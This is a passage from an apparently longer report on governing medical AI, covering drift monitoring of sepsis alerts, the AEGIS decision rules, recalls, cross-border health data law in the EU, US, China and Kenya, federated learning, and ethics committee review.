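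To avoid this, the hospital could hide the alert for a small random group of patients, so that the alert cannot affect their outcomes. With 5% of patients in the group, the hospital would see only 2.5 cases a month and need more than three and a half years to collect 109. This would also withhold a warning from sick people, so an ethics committee should judge the plan beforehand. Alternatively, reviewers can decide whether each patient was already developing sepsis when the alert went off, regardless of what happened afterwards. This withholds no warnings, but doctors will disagree about the early cases, which the alert is meant to find.

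### AEGIS, a set of automatic decision rules

A hospital or company also has to decide what to do about a bad result, preferably before it has one. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turned such decisions into software and tried it on the records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital. In each round, the software adds a new batch of records to the training data, retrains a sepsis model and tests it on a fixed set of 4,067 patients whom it never uses for training. It then applies these rules in order:

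- Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
- Send it to clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
- Approve it with closer monitoring if 30% to 70% of 34 key inputs have shifted, or if its scores for fairness or explainability are poor.
- Otherwise approve it.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or clearly lower than on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. The software can therefore approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one in the same round. The worst outcome is an alarm in a round where the new version is rejected, because the version in use is failing and there is no approved replacement.

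| Round | Newest batch of records | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary records from the same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Approve with closer monitoring |
| 7 | Ordinary records | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
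| 9 | Ordinary records | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to trigger each possible decision. Before the rejection in round 10, they reversed the labels of 80% of the septic patients and 30% of the others, and added random noise to every measurement. This shows that the software blocks a severely corrupted model, but not that it would catch the smaller faults a hospital is more likely to have. The AUROC fell only from 0.922 to 0.912 in that round, so the model would have passed a check of ranking alone.

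The results also show problems with the rules. In round 8, the model's sensitivity was 0.026 below that of the first approved version, so the software should have sent the model to clinical review, but it approved the model instead. In round 9, it approved a version that raised false alarms for 14% of patients without sepsis, compared with 7% for the first version. And if 80% of inputs shifted, the rules would trigger neither closer monitoring, whose range ends at 70%, nor the alarm, whose range starts at 90%.

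The tolerance of 0.015 is also small for the amount of data. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the first training set, the fixed set had about 360 cases, and a sensitivity near 72% is uncertain by four or five percentage points either way. Comparing two versions on the same patients reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples and describe all their thresholds as illustrative.

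A demonstration on old records starts with every diagnosis already known. It cannot show whether a working hospital would get diagnoses in time, how many false alarms staff would tolerate before ignoring them, or whether patients would be safer. The sepsis model used measurements from the whole intensive care stay, including those taken after sepsis began, which a model on a ward could not do. Afdideh and colleagues call the work a proof of concept rather than a clinical evaluation, and did not measure how much staff time the approach would take.

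In live use, people have sometimes done the monitoring. Nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan to pause Epic's sepsis alerts, and managers at Penda Health tracked unresolved red alerts. Both methods worked because people could see the alerts, so neither would reveal when the system failed to issue an alert it should have.

### Who has to monitor

EU device law makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must actively collect data on a device's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities. The regulation counts a deterioration in performance as an incident. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. These rules cover drift in principle, but a manufacturer can count the cases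 its device missed only if someone finds them.

The EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale. A hospital that uses the system must monitor how it operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the hospital must stop using it and inform the provider. The Act's high-risk duties are due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

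US reporting rules focus on individual events. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause such harm if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that drift does not fit the usual categories of malfunction. When the sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the software has still worked as its designers intended in every case, and the harm can be seen only by adding up results across cases.

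On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices in real-world use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where their data come from, how they combine automatic checks with expert review, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on old records or fixed test sets, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA promised to consider them but stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance and proposed no change in policy, so the consultation itself created no new duty to monitor.

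### What hospitals do in practice

A national survey suggests that most US hospitals with predictive AI do some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used such tools in 2024. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. 82% evaluated at least some models for accuracy on their own data, and 71% did so for all or most.

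The survey probably overstates how closely hospitals watch their models. Its question covers "evaluation or monitoring", so a single check a month after launch counts the same as a monthly control chart. The hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited took part, and 18% answered "don't know" to the question on monitoring.

Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 62% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The gap in local accuracy testing widened in a year. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 66% to 76% in larger systems and went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

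### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Regulators have recorded few failures of AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3%. These 60 devices had 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices that took the same route to market.

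Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a slightly different set of devices and dates in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Problems with how people used the device were the most common, affecting 12 of the 43.

Not all these recalls were related to AI. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware. The recall rate was 12.1% for these combined devices and 2.1% for standalone software, which includes the sepsis alert.

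The two studies' results also differ on whether better evidence before sale prevents recalls. A link is plausible, but its size is uncertain. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues estimate a 39% higher recall rate for devices with missing clinical study information, but their confidence interval runs from 16% lower to 252% higher.

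*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a recall rate of 5.8%, which is lower than for comparable devices without AI. This does not prove that the AI devices are safe, because some of their failures are harder to recognise than a cracked implant. A patient whose sepsis the software failed to flag looks like any other patient who became very ill. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so the recall figures will not include a drifting model that a company corrects in a routine update.

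Incident reports have similar gaps. Babic and colleagues examined 943 US reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five products, mainly a blood glucose meter and a system for identifying microbes. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether a health professional had made the report. Only two reports described deaths, and the device apparently played no part in either. A company with many reports may simply be more diligent about reporting than its competitors.

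Newer data sets are larger, such as the 1,841 reports up to July 2025 in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. But calculating a rate of harm also requires knowing how often people used the devices. Comparing countries is difficult too. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* found that the detail in reports varied between regulators and that the standard naming system for devices has no code for AI, so researchers had to search partly by hand.

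Recalls and incident reports can reveal sudden, visible failures, but they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. A low number of them is weak evidence that a model has not drifted.

### Recalibrating, retraining, rolling back or switching off

Once a hospital has confirmed a decline, the right response depends on the cause. Recalibration, the smallest repair, suits a model that still ranks patients well but gives risks that are too high or too low, as when sepsis becomes rarer. It requires little data because it may need only one new number. Three months at 2% prevalence yield 30 sepsis cases, enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 36%. That is a rough correction, but it is still useful when the uncorrected scores may be wrong by a factor of five.

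Recalibration does not help if the model has lost information, as happens when a painkiller hides a fever. Retraining may help, but it needs many more cases and can also do damage. If the alert has influenced the records, the new version can learn from them that dangerous measurements are harmless. Faulty records also do harm, and in AEGIS every batch enters the training data, even when the software rejects the model trained on it. After round 10, more than half of the training records were corrupted, and the next version would have learned from them too.

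A model can also lose an old ability while learning a new one, which Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. Afdideh and colleagues' second experiment may be an example. They trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added scans taken before surgery. They measured the overlap between the model's outlines and the experts', where 1 is perfect. On new batches of pre-surgery scans, the overlap rose from 0.836 to 0.931. On a fixed set of 200 post-treatment scans, it rose to 0.742, then fell to 0.698 as more pre-surgery scans were added. Part of that decline could be chance, but a company that tested only on its newest patients would have seen a clear overall improvement, with one small dip from 0.910 to 0.900. The framework rejected the last five versions because they did worse on the fixed set than the version already released.

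Rolling back a model means reinstalling its previous version. This is quick and works well when an update caused the fault. It is usually useless against drift, because the older version would be used on the same changed patient population and is often further out of date.

How cautious it is to switch the alert off depends on what replaces it. With the painkiller in use, the alert still catches 55 of 100 septic patients. If the hospital turns it off, nurses have to find those patients themselves, possibly after years of relying on the alert. They might do better with the alert on and a warning that a normal temperature no longer means much. Switching it off makes more sense when false alarms keep staff from other work, or when the software gives dangerous advice that staff may follow. In either case the hospital needs a fallback ready, such as a simple paper score and extra checks, because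 it may need one the same day.

### The objection that small hospitals cannot afford this

If each record takes ten minutes to review, two doctors who each review 336 records for every 1,000 patients spend a combined 112 hours. At the hospital in country B, that is 56 hours a month for one alert. Healthcare Dive reports that access to money could affect whether US hospitals test their AI tools locally, and the survey results for independent hospitals are consistent with this.

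Small hospitals also have less data. Even with unlimited staff and sepsis in 10% of its patients, a hospital with 100 admissions a month would need 11 months to detect a fall in a model's sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

If ten such hospitals pooled their results, they could detect a fall in sensitivity that affected them all within about a month. The company that sells the alert is well placed to organise this because it has customers in many places, but it would then be judging its own product. If the company is abroad, sending it records would also be subject to the rules on cross-border transfer. Pooling can also hide a fault at a single hospital. If sensitivity falls to 70% at only one of the ten, the pooled figure falls to 79%, which would take more than eight years to detect. The affected hospital's own data would reveal the fall in 11 months, so whoever runs the pool also has to report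 each hospital's results separately.

Any hospital can afford some monitoring. Software can automatically count alerts, check inputs and record versions, and a doctor can review the case of every patient who went to intensive care with sepsis and no prior alert. This review could reveal within weeks a fault as large as the one involving the painkiller, though it will not measure sensitivity precisely.

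A hospital unable to do even this may still have reason to use the alert. A small hospital with few specialists on duty at night may have the most to gain, and an alert that has slipped to catching 70% of cases probably still helps if the nurses would otherwise notice only half. The argument against use is stronger for software whose mistakes nobody on site can recognise. If a hospital with no radiologist buys software to read X-rays, no one there can find the missed cases, however much time they have.

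## Sending health data and models across borders

Hospitals that pool their results have to send information to whoever combines them. The company that sells the fictional sepsis alert is in country A and the hospital is in country B, so pooling would involve a cross-border transfer. This means making health data, or a model that may reveal them, available in another country. An engineer in country A who opens a record on the hospital's own server has received that patient's data, even if nobody copies a file.

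### What crosses the border

Suppose the alert runs on a server in country A and scores every patient once an hour. Patients' data can then leave country B in six ways:

| Flow | What leaves country B | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Old records with sepsis diagnoses | Before the first version |
| Live queries | Temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory values | Every hour for each patient |
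| Remote access | Whatever an engineer sees while fixing a fault | When something breaks |
| Monitoring logs | Scores, alerts and later diagnoses | Every month |
| Retraining data | New records with confirmed diagnoses | Once a year |
| The model | Parameters that the hospital has refitted to its own patients | After local retraining |

If the hospital's 500 monthly patients stay five days each, the live queries alone come to 60,000 a month. The hospital could avoid sending them by running the alert on its own server. The company would then send the model to the hospital, and the patients' measurements would stay there. But the company would still want the logs and the new records, and its engineers would still need access.

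Whether a model can reveal information about individual patients depends on how it works. A simple statistical model with a few dozen parameters, fitted to 10,000 patients, has too few parameters to store anyone's record. A nearest-neighbour model compares each new patient with the most similar old ones, so it has to keep the old records, and sending the model sends them too. Large language models fall between these two because they sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word.

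### Why one permission does not cover a changing system

The alert keeps sending data abroad, and what it sends can change, whereas a traditional study might send one data set once, for one purpose. Suppose patients agree that the company in country A may receive their vital signs and blood results to calculate a score. A year later, a new version also reads nurses' notes, which may mention a patient's HIV status or name a relative. The company then moves its server to country C and hires a subcontractor to process the notes. Each change looks minor, but together they affect what data are sent, who receives them and where, so the transfer no longer matches what patients agreed to.

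A predetermined change control plan doesn't solve this, because it gives the company no right to the records. The fictional plan requires training records from ten hospitals. If the law prevents two of them from exporting records, the company must find two others, and the new version may work less well for patients at the excluded hospitals.

As with consent to updates, one permission can cover a continuing flow of data if it clearly states which types of data, recipients, countries and purposes it allows, and when it ends.

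### Transfer rules in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area by three routes. Data can go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. For other countries, the sender needs safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses written by the Commission, and must check that local law does not undermine them. Without an adequacy decision or safeguards, the sender can rely only on exceptions for specific situations, such as explicit consent from a patient who knows the risks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, interprets these exceptions narrowly, so consent is a weak basis for regular, large-scale transfers such as 60,000 queries a month.

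Hospitals often pseudonymise records before sending them, replacing names with codes and keeping the key that links the two. The records remain personal data for the hospital. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that such data are not automatically personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A company receiving the records cannot assume it has no such means, because an admission time, an age and a series of blood pressures may fit only one patient.

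WHO describes a case in New Zealand in which a researcher removed the identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared it with researchers worldwide under a data agreement. One of the resulting projects showed that X-rays of the same person could be linked, so anyone with a named image could still have identified that patient in the set. The hosting platforms were asked to remove the data, but that does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

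In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Authorities should judge each case by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training records, and how likely it is that queries could reveal such data, even unintentionally. Both likelihoods must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A simple version of the sepsis alert would probably pass, but a nearest-neighbour version would not, and exporting it would count as a transfer of personal data. A language model trained on nurses' notes would need testing by people who try to extract the notes, and the result would hold only for the version they tested.

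The same question will matter in the European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health records. The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply only from March 2029. A company will need a permit from a national body and will analyse the records in a secure computing environment. It may train AI there but may take out only non-personal results, so it will have to leave the trained model in that environment unless it can show that the model is anonymous.

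To protect national security, the US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, has since April 2025 restricted access to Americans' data by "countries of concern", including China and Russia, and by people and companies linked to them. The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 people within 12 months, or human genomic data on more than 100. Unlike the GDPR, it applies even if the sender has anonymised or encrypted the data. A US hospital that sends data on 500 patients a month, or about 6,000 people a year, stays below the health threshold, but a US company that pools the records of two such hospitals exceeds it.

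Above the threshold, the US company could hire a Chinese supplier to run the alert if it met federal security requirements, but it could not sell or license the records to that supplier. The rule also treats licensing a chatbot as a sale of data if the seller knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce its health training data. The rule exempts federally funded research, FDA-regulated clinical investigations, and safety monitoring needed to keep an FDA authorisation, as long as the monitoring data are de-identified or pseudonymised. It has no general exemption for academic research. The monitoring logs might therefore qualify for an exemption, but not if the same records were used to develop a new product.

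China's rules also depend on how many people's data are exported. An organisation that exports sensitive personal information, which includes health data, on 10,000 or more people in a calendar year needs a government security assessment. Below that number, it generally needs a standard contract or a certificate. The assessment is valid for three years, but the exporter must apply again if the purpose, the type of data or the recipient's use of them changes, so some updates to the alert could require a new application. Separate controls on human genetic resources cover data on genes and genomes but exclude clinical records and images. These controls would apply to the alert only if an update added a genetic test.

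### Kenya's Data Protection Act

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) is stricter about health data than most other personal data. Section 48 allows a transfer if the sender gives the Data Commissioner, the national regulator, proof of appropriate safeguards. It also lists grounds on which a transfer may be necessary, such as a legal claim or the vital interests of someone who cannot consent. For sensitive data, which includes health data, section 49 requires both the person's consent and, in the text reproduced by ICT Policy Africa, "confirmation of appropriate safeguards". Section 50 covers processing that must run through a server or data centre in Kenya.

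The accompanying regulations, the Government of Kenya's *The Data Protection General Regulations 2021* (2021), deal separately with cases where the recipient passes the data on. They also list primary and secondary health care among the activities whose providers must use a server in Kenya. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Cross border Data Transfers* (2026) covers cloud storage and how organisations can demonstrate safeguards before, during and after a transfer. Demonstrating safeguards at each stage suits a continuing flow of data better than a single check at the start.

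Kenyan courts have enforced section 48. The law firm CMS describes a case in which medical information about workers at a Kenyan company was sent to Scotland for a lawsuit over work injuries. The High Court held that the transfer was incompatible with the Act because the Data Commissioner had to be informed and satisfied first, even if none of the workers had complained.

The *Digital Health Act* (2023) also covers disclosing sensitive data to organisations outside Kenya. The High Court declared parts of the Act unconstitutional, but Clyde & Co (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal suspended the decision, so the Act continues to operate during the appeal.

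### The alert under two laws

The alert's flows would need different permissions depending on where country B is. The table applies if the European Commission has not judged country A's data protection adequate.

| Flow | If country B is in the EU | If country B is Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Live queries and remote access | Standard clauses for a supplier that follows the hospital's instructions | Patients' consent, safeguards and a server in Kenya |
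| Monitoring logs | The same clauses, if the logs serve only the hospital | Consent that mentions the logs |
| Retraining data | A separate legal basis and a different set of clauses | Consent that mentions product development |
| Locally retrained model | A transfer of personal data, unless the model is anonymous | The same conditions if it reveals patients, though the Act was not written with models in mind |

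EU law treats retraining a model differently from using it to score patients because the company's role changes. The company processes data on the hospital's behalf when it scores patients, but if it uses the data to improve a product for other customers, it is pursuing its own purpose and takes on its own responsibility for the data. Signing a contract for scoring does not mean the hospital has agreed to retraining.

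The live queries are the harder problem under the Kenyan Act, because sepsis can leave a patient too confused to consent. Section 48 has an emergency ground for such patients, but section 49, as worded, requires consent for sensitive data without exception. A court might read the same ground into section 49. The hospital could avoid the question by running the alert on its own server, which would also meet the requirement to use a server in Kenya.

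A real case was similar to this example. *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures* (Gitonga, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court suspended the operations of Rology Medical Kenya, the local affiliate of an Egyptian company, until it registers and complies with the data protection and digital health laws. Hospitals used its AI-assisted platform to send X-rays and other images to radiologists. Officials of the Kenya Association of Radiologists accused Rology of exporting images without patients' consent. Rology replied that it only transmitted the images securely and that licensed Kenyan radiologists reviewed the reports.

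The court also found that state regulators had failed to make Rology comply, according to Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears*. The company said it had served more than 60,000 patients and supported 40 public health facilities. If those facilities have too few radiologists of their own, their patients may now wait longer for a diagnosis, a delay that earlier enforcement could have prevented.

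### Data colonialism and the harm of being left out

Most countries now have data protection laws that cover international transfers, but WHO warns that some have no law on such transfers. Research data in those countries "may be crossing borders without agreements or export permits in place". WHO also raises concerns about health data colonialism, in which researchers and companies from rich countries acquire health data from poorer ones to build algorithms or support research. The motive may be commercial, but the practice can also reflect unequal power between research institutions.

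Ethics dumping, another of WHO's concerns for low- and middle-income countries, means moving research to a country with weaker oversight because a committee at home would not allow it. If country A required consent to use old records and country B did not, the company could collect all its training records in country B without breaking either country's law.

Privacy rules alone do not prevent data colonialism. The hospital in country B could supply fully anonymised records on 6,000 patients a year and still be unable to afford the product the company builds from them. Indigenous communities have responded to similar problems with the CARE principles, which include collective benefit and the authority to control data. A contract could reflect these principles by, for example, giving the hospital free use of later versions or a say in what else the company may do with the records.

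Refusing to share data can also harm patients. Suppose the company trained the alert only in country A, where malaria is rare. Many patients in country B have uncomplicated malaria, which causes fever and a fast pulse, so specificity there is 70% instead of 90%. In a month with 50 septic patients and 450 others, the alert still catches 40 cases but raises 135 false alarms instead of 45. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 23%, and nurses may start to ignore them. Retraining the model on records from country B could correct this. A complete ban on exporting those records would protect patients' privacy but make their care worse, unless someone can retrain the model inside the country.

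### The dispute over Kenya's agreement with the United States

Kenya has been in court over a similar conflict between privacy and care. On 4 December 2025, it signed a five-year Health Cooperation Framework with the United States, worth about $2.5 billion, of which the US will pay up to $1.6 billion. According to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026), the framework covers HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, disease surveillance and digital health systems. It involves a continuing flow of health data to another country, though it is not an AI agreement.

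The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) and Okiya Omtatah, a senator, filed separate petitions against the framework. The Standard's *High Court suspends sections of Ruto-Trump health deal* (2025) reports that in COFEK's case, the High Court suspended the framework only so far as it allowed the transfer of health data. In Omtatah's case, the court suspended the whole framework on 19 December. A doctors' union and HIV groups asked the court to lift that suspension, but Nation reports that the court refused because the government had already filed a notice of appeal.

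COFEK later reached an agreement with the government and tried to withdraw its petition. The High Court refused because the constitutional questions remained open, according to Capital FM's *Court blocks withdrawal of petition challenging Kenya-US health data deal* (2026).

On 12 May 2026, the Court of Appeal lifted the freeze of 19 December without giving reasons. Omtatah complained that sensitive data could leave the country irreversibly before the judges explained their decision (Capital FM, *Omtatah seeks JSC Probe Into Appealate Judges Delayed Ruling reasons*, 2026). The reasons became public on 13 October. The judges said that some patients risked losing their lives, "which is an irreversible consequence" (Capital FM, *CoA Clears Kenya-US Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal*, 2026).

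Both sides therefore argued that they faced harm no later judgment could undo. The judges had good reason to put treatment first, but protecting it did not obviously require allowing the data transfers. The first order, in COFEK's case, had stopped the transfers and left the rest of the framework in place. That would be the better compromise unless the American funding depends on the data.

As of 25 November 2026, the two governments could implement the framework, but the Court of Appeal had not yet heard the appeal or decided whether the framework is constitutional. It is unclear whether the narrower order in COFEK's case still applies.

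Kenyan and US officials say that any shared data will be anonymised or aggregated. According to The Rio Times, the head of the US embassy did not say which data fields are collected or who receives them. Aggregation offers little protection when groups are small. If a village clinic reports one new HIV infection in a girl aged 15 to 19, her neighbours may know who she is. Outsiders could check the officials' claim if the governments published the list of fields and the smallest group that either may report. This matters beyond Kenya because the US has signed similar agreements with at least 36 countries, according to EFE's *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud* (2026).

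### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without moving patient records. In each round:

1. The company sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. The hospitals send their new parameters back.
4. The company averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.

Suppose three hospitals with 500, 300 and 200 patients obtain values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 for the parameter that determines how much temperature counts. The new shared value is the average weighted by each hospital's share of the patients, which is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.41.

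The parameters can still reveal patients' data. A logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. If a hospital trains it for one step on a single patient, the weight for each measurement changes in proportion to (p − y) × x, where p is the predicted probability of sepsis, y is 1 if the patient had sepsis and 0 if not, and x is the measurement. The model's constant term changes in proportion to p − y. Anyone who sees both changes can recover x by dividing the first by the second.

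For a septic patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C and a predicted probability of 30%, p − y is −0.7. The changes are then in the ratio −27.44 to −0.7, so dividing the first by the second recovers the patient's temperature. Training on hundreds of patients at once mixes their values and makes each one much harder to recover. However, researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from the updates of neural networks trained on small batches.

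Hospitals can hide their individual updates with random numbers that cancel out. If one hospital adds 7.3 to its value and another subtracts 7.3, the company learns only the sum of their values. But it can no longer see whether one hospital's update is based on corrupted records.

Another protection, differential privacy, adds random noise during training. In its simplest form, it guarantees that including or leaving out one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε protects patients better but requires more noise. The noise tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups of patients, because they have fewer records to average it out.

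Federated learning greatly reduces the data that leaves a hospital, but transfer law may still apply. The reasoning in Opinion 28/2024 suggests that a model update contains personal data if someone could recover personal data from it. Each hospital also needs computers and staff to do the training, and the hospitals that most need to pool their data often have the least of both.

### Bringing the analysis to the data

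Researchers can also work on records where they are stored. According to WHO, researchers using Denmark's "research machine" can link registries and analyse the data online but may not share or export the data. If a researcher in another country can see individual records, this remote access is still a transfer. It is not a transfer if the researcher sends only the code, local staff run it, and only anonymous results are sent back.

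The draft *Guidance for Ethics Committees Reviewing AI and DV* (Pahlevan-Ibrekic, Sokolchik and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach data visitation and describes it as giving access to diverse data without threatening privacy. That is too optimistic, because even totals can reveal what happened to one patient. Suppose a researcher asks how many of the 101 patients on a ward died and is told 12, then asks about the 100 patients under the age of 90 and is told 11. The only patient aged 90 or over must have died. A person who checks all the results before release can block such pairs of questions, but nobody can check a trained model's millions of parameters in the same way.

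Pahlevan-Ibrekic and colleagues also note that federated approaches make it harder to assign responsibility. If the alert learns from bad records that only the hospital can see, the company cannot find the fault, and the hospital may not know that its records caused it.

### Synthetic data and contracts

Synthetic data are artificial records that mimic the patterns in real ones. The hospital trains a generator on its patients and sends the company the generator's output, so that no row belongs to a real person. If the hospital has only one patient with a rare disease, the generator may reproduce that patient almost exactly, which threatens the patient's privacy, or leave the disease out, which makes the data less useful for other patients who have it. Synthetic records also cannot show that patients have changed since the hospital trained the generator, so monitoring still needs real records.

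All these arrangements need a contract, and when the company needs the actual records, the contract may be the main protection. It can limit how the company uses the records, ban onward transfers, give the hospital a right to inspect, and set a date for deletion. But a certificate of deletion does not prove that no copy remains in a backup. Few hospitals could afford to send an inspector to another country, and a contract between two companies does not bind country A's government, which could still demand the data. A contract is more useful when it limits what the company receives, since the hospital can check that itself.

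### Withdrawing from a trained model

If a patient in country B asks the hospital to withdraw her data, the hospital must use its key to find her code. The company must then find her data in its query logs, monitoring logs and training records, and in any copies held by subcontractors. A Council of Europe recommendation quoted by WHO calls for researchers to destroy or anonymise the data of anyone who withdraws from a study, without compromising the study's validity, and to tell the person. The passage does not mention models already trained on the data.

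Removing her influence from the model may mean retraining it. To reduce the computation this takes, the company can divide 10,000 training records into ten groups, train a model on each and average their predictions. When she withdraws, it then has to retrain only the model that used her record. But each model learns from only 1,000 patients, about 100 of them septic, so the alert may be less accurate. Other methods adjust the parameters without retraining. The company could check the result by comparing it with a model retrained without her record, but this would require the retraining it was trying to avoid.

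Device law can also delay the effect of a withdrawal. The fictional change control plan allows only one retraining a year, so if the patient withdraws a month after an update, her record influences the alert for at least another eleven months. If the next version fails its tests, the old one stays in use longer. Under federated learning, the hospital can delete her record itself, but the shared model has already been trained on it.

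When a patient objects to a company's use of her record, a sensible rule would be to delete it immediately, leave it out of all future training, and test whether the current model could reveal it. A simple sepsis alert almost certainly could not, and one patient in 10,000 hardly changes its scores, so she loses little by waiting for a retrained model. If a language model can repeat a sentence from her notes, the company should withdraw the model or block that output at once. If her objection is that a foreign company profits from her records, deletion will do little for her, because the company can keep selling the version it has already trained.

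## What ethics committees can review and what AI literacy requires

Before a study starts, an ethics committee can ask what will happen to a trained model if a patient withdraws her records. The committee can ask this only if the researchers submit the study, and the answer is useful only if somebody has time to read it and at least one member can judge it. Money and training can make up for a lack of time or knowledge, but they don't get more studies submitted. Changing the law so that committees receive more studies leaves them less time for each.

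### Studies that never reach a committee

The CIOMS guidelines allow exemptions from ethics review for studies that use public data or observe public behaviour, provided that researchers anonymise or code anything that could identify a person or group. WHO cites Switzerland, where the law requires no review of research on anonymised data, and the UK, where researchers need no ethics approval to study social media posts, location data, or anonymised health records supplied under an agreement.

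The reasoning is that a record cannot hurt anyone if nobody can trace it, but some harm does not depend on tracing. WHO mentions research in which AI inferred people's sexual orientation from facial images more accurately than human judges did. Such software could endanger people in a country that punishes homosexuality, even if their photographs were never in the study.

Dividing a study between institutions can also remove the requirement for ethics review. In one experiment, Facebook altered what users saw in their news feeds to test whether this changed the mood of their posts. Facebook said it had reviewed the experiment internally. Researchers at Cornell University took part, but Cornell's review board decided that they were not directly engaged in research on people because Facebook had already collected the data. No independent committee reviewed the experiment beforehand. A company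 and a university could divide a medical AI study in the same way, although this experiment did not involve AI.

A similar gap affects crowd workers, the people who label training data for small payments, often through online platforms. Workers who only mark tumours on X-rays are doing a researcher's job and are not usually research participants, but they become participants if the researchers study their behaviour. WHO describes how a team can get around this by collecting information about its workers in one study, removing their names, and analysing it in a second. Workers who filter violent or disturbing material can suffer psychological harm, yet a committee that considers only participants would overlook them. In New Zealand, committees may also consider the safety of the research team, which can include these workers.

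Companies have further reasons not to submit their research. WHO reports that many are not used to doing so, want to protect their intellectual property, or find committees too slow. Hospital researchers usually have to go through their hospital's committee, but a company may use an internal committee or pay a commercial one. Either could do careful work, but an internal committee depends on the company for its existence, and a commercial one depends on it for fees. WHO suggests that governments check whether such committees are independent in practice.

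### DeepMind and the Royal Free

The collaboration between DeepMind and the NHS shows how much can depend on the label the parties choose. In 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London agreed to give DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The records were for Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a fixed formula that the NHS already used, so it was not an AI system.

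The hospital and the company treated the transfer as part of direct care, for which the NHS assumes patients consent. But most of these patients did not have a kidney injury, and the app was still in development. The National Data Guardian, who advises the UK government on patient data, objected that patients would not have expected the hospital to share their records to test an app. In July 2017, the UK's data protection regulator found that the hospital had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough.

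An ethics committee with no knowledge of AI could have asked why a test of a kidney alert needed the records of so many people without kidney disease. But no committee reviewed the project, so better training for committee members would have made no difference. The data protection regulator acted only after the records had been transferred.

### Members who cannot judge the study

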